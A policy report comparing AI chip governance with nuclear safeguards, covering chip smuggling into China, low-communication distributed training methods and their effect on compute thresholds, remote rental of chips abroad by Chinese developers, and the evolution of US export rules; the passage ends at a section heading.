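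Chips are easier to count than fissile material, so counting can't explain a difference of that size. States guard fissile material at a limited number of sites, and hardly anyone has a lawful commercial use for a kilogram of plutonium. AI chips are ordinary merchandise, and selling the controlled ones is not illegal inside China, so shops there can sell smuggled chips. The supply is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Its median estimates show smuggling tripling from 2024 to 2025, slightly faster than the market, but the intervals are too wide to put much weight on the difference.

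Because compute has no dangerous minimum, the harm from a leak is also a matter of degree, whereas a nuclear regime that let through a third of a country's bomb material would have failed. If Epoch's median is right, smuggling gave China roughly half as much compute again as it got from legal imports and its own factories. That is a large leak, and at the top of Epoch's range, smuggling would have supplied more compute than those other sources combined. But every batch the authorities stop leaves China with that much less compute, however many got through before it.

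## Training one model on chips in separate places

Two pieces of plutonium, each below the critical mass, can sustain a chain reaction together only if they are close enough for neutrons from one to hit the other. Storage sites space their containers apart for this reason, and a bomb has to bring its material together. AI chips in different cities, by contrast, can train one model as long as a network connects them, and whether that is practical depends on how much data they have to exchange.

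The contrast is weaker if chips correspond to centrifuges. Two enrichment plants in different provinces can each produce half the uranium for a bomb. But someone must then move kilograms of metal or gas to one place, whereas two data centers combine their work by sending numbers over a cable.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The most common way to spread a training run over many chips is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. At every step, each group runs a different batch of text through its copy and calculates a gradient, which lists how much to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. Training takes many thousands of steps, and in the ordinary method no group can start the next step until the averaging is done.

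The gradient is as long as the model. With 72 billion weights and 4 bytes per number, one full update is

72 × 10^9 × 4 bytes = 288 GB, or 2,304 gigabits.

Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, one update takes 2,304 seconds to send, about 38 minutes. If the computing for each step takes 40 seconds, which is realistic for a few groups of chips training a model of this size, the chips will be idle more than 98 percent of the time. Inside a data center, a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's GB200 generation can send 28.8 terabits per second to the rest of the building, enough for the whole update in less than a tenth of a second. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model of 671 billion weights over such connections by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years.

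### Exchanging less, and less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each group work alone for a long time between exchanges. (The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind.) Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using only the fast links inside its building. The copies drift apart.
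3. Each group m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives its total change over the round: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The groups send each other these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of groups.
5. They treat the average as the gradient for one large step, apply it to θ, and start the next round from the result.

If step 5 only subtracted the average, the new weights would be the mean of all the copies. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. This produced much better models than plain averaging.

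The method works because copies that start from the same point tend to improve in compatible ways, at least for a while. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged changes once every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 that ordinary training reached with the same data and compute. Exchanging changes less often did some harm, as perplexity was 2.9 percent higher when the groups synchronized every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. The largest model tested had only 400 million weights, so the experiment left open whether the method would work on models large enough to be useful.

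A second technique makes each exchange smaller. SparseLoCo, presented in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines infrequent exchanges with heavy compression. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a model of 72 billion weights. In that run, each group split its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction of about 146 times. The group kept whatever it didn't send and added most of it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

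For the 72-billion-weight example, compression cuts the 38 minutes to about 16 seconds. The two techniques are worth separating. Exchanging uncompressed changes every 30 steps, or every 20 minutes of computing, would still leave the chips idle about two thirds of the time. Compressing as well would keep them busy about 99 percent of the time, if sending one update were all that a group had to do. (It also has to download the updates from the other groups, and with many groups this takes longer.)

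Two later versions of DiLoCo reduce the time chips spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them in turn, so data crosses the network steadily instead of in bursts, and the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. All the groups still have to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central server collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others continue without it. The Google team also ran the method on two generations of the company's own chips at once, where the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18 percent even before the team added some artificial variation. The resulting model scored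 about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest. An organization with a mixed collection of chips could therefore use all of them in one run.

### What developers have trained so far

The first well-known model trained over the internet was INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024. Up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips trained its 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens (word fragments). In each round, the chips computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent about 8.3 minutes exchanging updates between groups, so they were computing about 82 percent of the time.

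Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is about seven times larger. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without asking permission. A blockchain-based system paid the participants. A validator tested whether each group's changes reduced the model's error before including them. On average 17 groups contributed to a round, and at least 70 took part at some point.

Lidin and colleagues report about 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They also report that each group's connection was limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 2 GB would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. Eight times the bandwidth would give roughly the reported time,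 so perhaps the limits applied to each of a group's eight chips. If they applied to a whole group, the chips would have been computing nearer two thirds of the time.

The same researchers compared the model with others on standard tests. The table shows the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, on which random guessing would score about 25 percent.

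| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Tokens | MMLU, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | conventional cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2 | conventional cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 |
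| Llama 2 70B | conventional cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matches two conventionally trained models of its size on this test, and it does somewhat worse than Llama 2 70B on most of the others. The models also differ in data and recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. An earlier report on the same run gave an MMLU score of 61.1, and the final version had an extra phase of training on a small amount of better data, so the choice of text may explain several points of the final score. The result shows that a loose group of participants can train a respectable model of this size over the internet, which nobody had done before. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind today's leading models.

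Consilience scored no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 did worse than a smaller Llama. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable overall as a conventionally trained model from the same period with 1.5 billion weights. But that model used a similar amount of compute, so Epoch considers the loss in capability from the low-communication method modest.

These are small runs by current standards. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took

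6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI put the largest runs over the internet at about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest conventional ones.

The newest result is from April 2026, when *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The sites were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can supply, and the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second and the new method needed 0.84. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

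All of these runs are pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Later phases are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Different machines can produce the attempts independently, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 machines and used them to train an existing model further. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite a benchmarking study suggesting that the result was worse than the original model, though they note that flaws unrelated to the distributed method could explain this. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, a smaller share of the total needs fast links.

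### What extra copies cost

Training independent copies wastes some compute, because between exchanges each group works on weights that lack the other groups' latest updates. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this waste by training models of many sizes with one, two, four or eight copies, using the same total amount of text and an exchange every 30 steps. At 35 million weights, eight copies had a prediction error 3.9 percent higher than ordinary training. At 2.4 billion weights, the error with eight copies was 1.1 percent higher, and two copies did slightly better than ordinary training.

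A 1.1 percent gap in error corresponds to a much larger gap in compute, because error falls slowly as compute grows. In these experiments the error of an ordinary model was roughly proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of weights, and the compute was proportional to N². An ordinary model about 11 percent smaller would therefore have matched the eight-copy model with about 20 percent less compute.

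Epoch AI used the same experiments to compare eight copies with a single copy trained by DiLoCo, which does a little better than ordinary training, and concluded that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much compute for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in copies costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 copies, which is about 8^4.4, need

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

times as much. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has tried anything like 10,000 copies.

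The penalty may shrink as models grow, which would help developers of large models most, but the evidence is mixed for the largest models tested. With four copies, the gap fell from 2.0 percent at 35 million weights to 0.3 percent at 2.4 billion, and was still 0.3 percent at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the training settings for their largest models instead of tuning them, so the comparison is imperfect. Google later found that eight groups matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion weights, but it compared benchmark scores, which might not reveal a loss equivalent to a fifth of the compute.

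Separation partly offsets this waste by reducing the time lost to chip failures, each of which stops a very large synchronized system. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, an assumption they call aggressive. Ordinary training, even with software that drops failed chips and carries on, did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for eight separate groups. The groups therefore did about 1.5 times as much useful work, enough to cancel the waste Epoch estimates for eight copies. With 150,000 chips the gap was smaller, at 88 percent for ordinary training and 98 percent for separate groups.

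### Linking very large sites

A developer with enough money can avoid the efficiency losses by paying for bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than any American power plant can supply. It would place a data center beside each of 23 gas plants in the eastern United States that have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. About 4,800 km of fiber would connect the data centers in a ring.

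This design uses ordinary data parallelism, with the sites exchanging gradients after every step. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, a thousand times more than Covenant-72B. Very large runs can process very large batches of text at each step, and Epoch estimates that this one would take about 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds per step. Bandwidth is a harder problem than distance. Light in fiber covers the 4,800 km in about 24 milliseconds, but sending the gradients would need 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. At that bandwidth, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. In the worst case, where computing stops completely during the exchange, training would take 5 percent longer.

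Epoch estimates that the fiber cable and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build without their chips. The study is a design exercise, and Epoch acknowledges that the particular power plants might not be available. Still, the study makes a strong case that distance alone does not prevent a rich company from training one model in many places.

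Several companies already do this on a smaller scale. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, according to Kryś and colleagues, though neither company has published the distances. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft alone has signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to the analyst Dylan Patel in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Mark Russinovich, a Microsoft executive quoted in *Multicluster training*, thinks training across data centers is inevitable at the scale models are reaching.

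Most leading developers nevertheless prefer one large campus if they can get the power for it. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software for saving and restarting a run. A network across several states needs permits in all of them. A single campus is also the safer choice, because it can run any method that works across separate sites, while a future method that needs much more communication might work only on one site. The main reason to split training across sites is electricity. In the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of committing several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as large as they can and to link sites only for runs that no single one can power. Its *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that companies still plan several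 multi-gigawatt campuses by 2030, even though training across campuses is becoming easier.

### The effect on size thresholds

A rule can apply to the total compute in a training run or to the number of chips in one place. Legally, the first kind covers a run however many buildings it uses. It may even be stricter on scattered runs, because the compute they waste counts toward the total, so a developer reaches a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a slightly worse model. But to enforce the rule, a government has to find out about the runs, and it usually relies on large clusters being easy to see. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that thresholds work only while training an advanced model requires large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Training methods that need little communication between chips weaken the first condition, and more efficient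 algorithms weaken the second.

Linked campuses pose little problem for such rules. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch's design would contain about 110,000 chips and draw as much power as a small city, so any plausible size limit would cover it. But a developer could evade the rules by spreading a run across many small sites that look unrelated. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. They note that a developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, none of which would see all of it. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), training across separate sites can pass proposed thresholds, but its cost rises steeply with scale.

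Lowering the size limit helps only up to a point, because it brings in universities and ordinary businesses and gives inspectors many more places to visit. Counting all the chips under common control is more direct, and American export rules have partly done this through a provision on linked data centers. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. A standard agreement lets a state exempt about a kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium from inspection, and that allowance covers the whole country, so spreading material over more buildings gains nothing. The equivalent for chips would need a register of who owns them. Splitting chips into small groups is also limited by memory. In DiLoCo, each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, so very small groups cannot train very large models unless several groups share each copy, which needs more communication. Some proposals therefore limit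 memory as well as computing speed.

The change matters more for smuggled chips, many of which reach China in small batches. The owners of these batches could now, in principle, combine them over a network for a large training run, with some loss of efficiency. They would have to agree to cooperate and give up the income the chips were earning from other uses. Until recently, it was reasonable to assume that such batches were useless for large training runs unless somebody gathered them in one building.

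How soon this affects enforcement depends on how much compute people can pool. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At that rate, internet runs would pass 10^25 FLOP roughly a year after Covenant-72B, but growth from a tiny base rarely stays that fast. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer project of its kind. At its peak it had enough computing power for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, if all of it had been usable for training. Epoch doesn't expect pooled projects to catch up with the leading companies this decade, but it expects them to limit which models regulators can control by watching big data centers.

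Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips remain relevant, because training in separate places changes where the compute can be without reducing how much a developer needs. If anything, the developer needs more. The leading companies can also adopt any improvement volunteers make to the method, and they have far more chips to use it on.

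## Using chips in another country without moving them

A developer that can't import AI chips can rent chips that someone else legally installed abroad, so it doesn't have to collect smuggled chips and link them over a network.

### What happens in a rental

Several companies usually stand between a chip and its user. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* reports that DataSection, a Japanese company, plans to buy 587 servers containing 4,696 Nvidia B200 chips from a Taiwanese manufacturer. It will install them near Bangkok for a customer based in the United States. The chips enter Thailand as an ordinary import, and the customer never takes delivery of them.

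Training a model on rented chips goes roughly as follows:

1. The customer signs a contract for a number of chips and a period, and gets login details. Large customers often take whole servers and install their own software on them.
2. It uploads its training program and its data.
3. It starts the run by typing commands, and follows the progress reports from its own office.
4. The chips produce the weights, which stay on disks in the data center.
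5. The customer downloads the weights, or leaves them there and rents chips to answer its own users' questions.

Only data crosses a border during all this, and there isn't much of it. A trillion tokens of text takes up about 4 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, uploading it takes

4 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 32,000 seconds,

or about nine hours, and twenty times as much text takes about a week. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. If each weight takes one byte, the finished model downloads in a little over six hours. The heavy traffic that makes it hard to train across separate sites stays inside the building, so the distance to the customer hardly matters.

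The provider knows what it bills for, which is the name on the contract, the number of chips and the hours. It can also measure power and network traffic, and from these it can estimate how much computing the customer did. A B200 has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If one customer used all 4,696 of DataSection's chips for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, the total would be

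4,696 × 0.4 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP,

more than three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The pattern of use is informative too. Training tends to keep all the chips busy at once, with regular bursts of traffic between servers, while inference rises and falls with the demand from users.

What the model is for is much harder to find out. When a customer rents whole servers, its own software runs the machines, it can encrypt its disks, and the contract will normally forbid the provider to look. An operator with physical control of a server could try to read the data in its memory anyway, but Nvidia's data-center chips since the H100 have a mode that encrypts data during processing to prevent this. (A company that hosts the model itself and sells answers is in a different position, because it can read every question.)

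### Possession and use

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, discussed the January 2025 US rule that would have licensed AI chip exports worldwide. Unlike missiles or other weapons, he said, AI chips do not need to be in the user's basement, because "you can dial in remotely". A government generally has to possess a missile to launch it, so border checks on missiles also limit who can use them. But a company in one country can run computations on chips in another.

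American rules left this gap open for years, at least as most companies read them. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly specify whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. The Commerce Department did not post a rule aimed specifically at remote access until November 2026.

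### Enrichment and electricity across borders

The nearest nuclear counterpart to chip rental is the trade in enrichment. Urenco, which has plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, enriches uranium for power companies in many countries. The customer supplies natural uranium, pays for the work and receives the enriched product. The industry prices the work in separative work units, a measure of how much sorting of isotopes the plant has to do. Suppose a customer wants 1 kg of reactor fuel at 4.5 percent uranium-235, and the plant leaves 0.25 percent in the waste. The customer then has to supply

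(4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 9.2 kg

of natural uranium and pay for about 6.9 units. A large reactor needs about 20 tonnes of such fuel a year, so its owner sends about 184 tonnes and buys nearly 140,000 units. Separative work is divisible, like compute, and the customer never has to own or even see a centrifuge.

Uranium enriched abroad has to travel in steel cylinders to the customer's country or to a fuel factory. Officials can weigh the cylinders and measure the enrichment, and in most countries the uranium comes under safeguards on arrival. By contrast, the weights of a model trained on rented chips abroad come back as an encrypted file in ordinary internet traffic, and customs officials have no practical way to tell that file from a film.

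Another difference is that the enrichment company runs its own centrifuges and sets the level of enrichment, so a customer who wanted bomb-grade uranium would have to ask for it. A chip renter operates the chips itself and doesn't have to tell the owner what it is making. Renting chips is closer to leasing out centrifuges by the month and letting foreign customers operate them unobserved, which no exporter would agree to.

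Electricity is the other nuclear product that people use across borders. Croatia co-owns the Krško reactor in Slovenia and takes half of its output, so it benefits from a reactor without having uranium or plutonium on its territory. The electricity it receives would not help it make a weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is paying for answers from a model that someone else hosts, since the customer never gets the weights. The comparison is imperfect because answers can help with an attack or be used to train another model, which electricity can't do in any comparable way.

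A customer who rents chips for training therefore ends up with the valuable product, as a buyer of enrichment does, even though no controlled object crosses the border to them, as with electricity. Nuclear trade does not combine these two features.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Figures on chip rental are less informative than figures on smuggling, because most describe a region's total capacity or a single company's contracts without giving the Chinese share.

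Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk that Malaysia had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said some of it was for Microsoft and some for companies like Oracle, which he thought were probably building for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among other clients. He said a lot of the rest was ByteDance directly and other Chinese companies. If all 3 gigawatts powered H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server, they would run about 2.1 million chips. The number in Chinese use must be far lower, since the 3 gigawatts also includes other customers, ordinary data centers and possibly unfinished buildings. But even a third of 2.1 million would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. ByteDance also rents from American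 companies, and Patel called it a top customer at Oracle and Google.

Most of the 2026 evidence is about Moonshot. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* relays a July Bloomberg report that Moonshot had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through its investor Alibaba. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba called that claim "completely groundless" but did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips of some kind. One person familiar with Moonshot's procurement said the company also went through Southeast Asia to get access to Blackwell chips, the newer generation that includes the B200 and B300. It was unclear whether Moonshot rented or bought the Blackwell chips.

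Later in the year, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips for inference, and had asked about capacity for training, according to a CNBC report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The same article reports that Nvidia told data centers to keep Chinese customers to at most 49 percent of their capacity. A limit that high suggests that some sites were near or above it. It would still let a site with 100,000 chips rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers.

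Host countries have come to depend somewhat on this business. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) warns that limits on serving Chinese companies may affect the country's planned data centers, worth about $23 billion (at roughly 32 baht to the dollar). Thailand has that much at stake, but the sum covers data centers of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese firms rent.

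Prices help explain why a Chinese company would use chips abroad. According to documents that Bloomberg obtained, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where US rules ban them. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* puts the value at 13.5 million yuan per server, roughly 350 percent above the going rate in the United States. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If they are genuine, renting smuggled chips in China costs several times what it would elsewhere, and the company renting them need not be the one that smuggled them.

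A commentary for the Asia Society argues, against critics, that the controls are working when they push Chinese developers onto worse chips or into renting abroad, because they were meant to create that friction. The argument is more convincing for worse chips than for rental. A company that trains on Huawei hardware has slower machines and less mature software, while one that rents B200s in Malaysia gets the same chip as its American competitors. The renter does pay a middleman and risk losing access, but how much friction this creates depends mostly on how likely it is to lose access.

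### The allegation about Kimi K3

The best-known accusation of this kind came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On July 22, 2026, he wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation, and had accessed such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. His main charge was that Moonshot had built its K3 model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable.

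Moonshot did not immediately respond, AsiaOne reported, and it had still not responded publicly a day later, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". The head of Moonshot's enterprise business had earlier denied that K3 was distilled and credited its improvement to a new architecture, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料*. His denial did not mention servers. Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about its chips at the end of July.

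The public evidence for the Thai servers is thin. AFP's account of the post doesn't give the number of servers, any dates or the name of a Thai operator, and Kratsios himself used the word "likely". K3's existence doesn't prove the claim either. If Alibaba's 20,000 chips are about as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so Moonshot may have been able to train a very large model without the Thai servers. However, Bloomberg's source also described a route to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, which makes the claim more plausible.

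News reports also differ on a detail that matters legally. AsiaOne reported that Moonshot had allegedly acquired GB300 servers and used them in Thailand, while AFP reported that it had allegedly acquired some servers and accessed others there. Buying the servers would probably have broken the export rules, but in July 2026 many companies believed that renting time on somebody else's was lawful. Either way, the allegation was one of the main reasons for the planned rule on remote access, according to a report in The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

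### A supply that someone can cut off

Rented chips are also easier to control than sold ones. A cloud provider can turn a customer away or close its account the same day, and it can keep records of what the customer used, which nobody gets from a smuggled chip. A chip in a Shenzhen data center works until it breaks, even if the US government objects to its owner. A reactor runs for decades, and although its supplier can withhold fuel, one load lasts a year or more. A government that expects a rival to get some computing power anyway might reasonably prefer that the rival rent it.

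How much a cutoff hurts a customer depends on when the provider makes it. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training. A customer that downloads the latest copy before being cut off on day 80 of a 100-day run can continue on other chips, losing perhaps a day's work and the time it takes to find those chips. After the run has finished, closing the account doesn't take back the weights. Customers who rent chips for inference are more exposed, because losing the chips stops their service, at least until they find replacements.

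Ending a contract also requires a provider willing to end it. Oracle and Google, as American companies, must obey American law wherever their data centers are. A Malaysian or Thai operator has less to fear from the US government, apart from losing its supply of new chips, and its expensive hardware earns nothing when idle. Restrictions can even help its business. The chief executive of Siam AI, a cloud company in Bangkok, said in January 2025 that more regulation would make cloud computing scarcer and let providers charge more, according to MGR Online's *Siam.AI Cloud คือใคร?*.

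Nuclear suppliers have used the same power. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and never received any enriched uranium from it. The cut-off worked, but Iranian officials have since cited it as a reason to enrich at home instead of relying on foreign services. Chinese officials already accept that argument. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has blocked imports of the H200, which Washington allows, to protect its own chip industry.

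The advantage disappears if the chips leave. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that had first gone legally to data centers in Southeast Asia. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers, then dealers took them apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

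Location checks would help against smuggling. The chip answers a signal from computers at known places, and the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. The Asia Society commentary suggests that if the United States could confirm that chips sent to Singapore had not gone on to Shenzhen, it could more safely loosen its licensing for other markets. But a customer in Shenzhen can still remotely use a chip that passes these checks in Singapore. Closing the rental market would also make smuggling more attractive. As National Law Review remarks, a data center had little reason to divert chips into China while it could apparently sell their computing power there legally. Smuggling and renting serve the same customers, so a government that restricts one should expect more of the other.

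### Finding out who the customer is

A provider can't refuse a customer without knowing who it is, and the name on a contract may not show who controls the company or uses the chips. Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents 5,000 chips. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it, and a firm in Beijing controls the holding company through several investors. Each layer has its own register, with different rules on what outsiders can see, and a provider that checks only the company it is dealing with finds a customer in Singapore. Even if the Singapore company is independent, it could share its login details or resell the capacity. The provider can check where connections come from, but a customer can route its traffic through a third country.

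It can be just as hard to tell who owns the supplier. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that Nvidia chips reached Alibaba in China through OBON, a small Thai company. OBON had bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro, making it Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in 2024 and 2025, and observers quoted by MGR Online asked whether its rental business was a front. A Thai member of parliament, summarizing Bloomberg's report, said that close relatives of Siam AI's chief executive own OBON. These are allegations, and Siam AI denies exporting AI servers to China, according to The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*. The politician said OBON had not responded, according to MGR Online. To judge OBON's order properly, an American chip seller would have needed to know about any family connection to Siam AI, the firm's size and its real customers.

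Checks of this kind are probably most reliable for the largest rentals from the largest providers. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting DataSection's 4,696 chips for 100 days would cost about $34 million, and a company doesn't usually sign a contract of that size with a stranger. ByteDance, for example, is publicly known to rent from Oracle and Google. The checks are less reliable for small new operators with one or two customers, and for developers who divide a run among several providers. Government inspectors can't easily make up for this. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, said that checking data centers without a list of where they and their chips are is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

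The Commerce Department's new rule puts much of the work on sellers. A company that sells chips to a foreign data center must obtain the results of the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in China indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center won't or can't answer, the seller must assume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. This check happens at the one point when the chips have to cross a border. It works less well after they arrive, because the data center's customers can change.

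## United States export rules on rented compute, 2022 to 2026

American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence to send listed items out of the United States or from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the regulations and decides on licence applications.

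The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject" to its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. Lawyers cited this guidance widely, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It covered cloud computing in general, which was reasonable when most people who rented foreign servers ran websites or payrolls on them, but it made less sense once the government was trying to keep computing power itself from particular companies.

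### Chips "for an entity"

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended mainly on the chips' destination country, so a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

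"For" is a broader word than "to". Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s because a company in Shanghai has agreed to rent all of them for three years. The chips go to the Malaysian company, but a lawyer could easily argue that they are for the Shanghai company. If the Malaysian company instead buys them with no particular customer in mind, and the Shanghai company rents a tenth of them a year later, hardly anyone would say that the original shipment was for Shanghai. The bureau didn't say at what point between these two cases a shipment counts as being for the renter.

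### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

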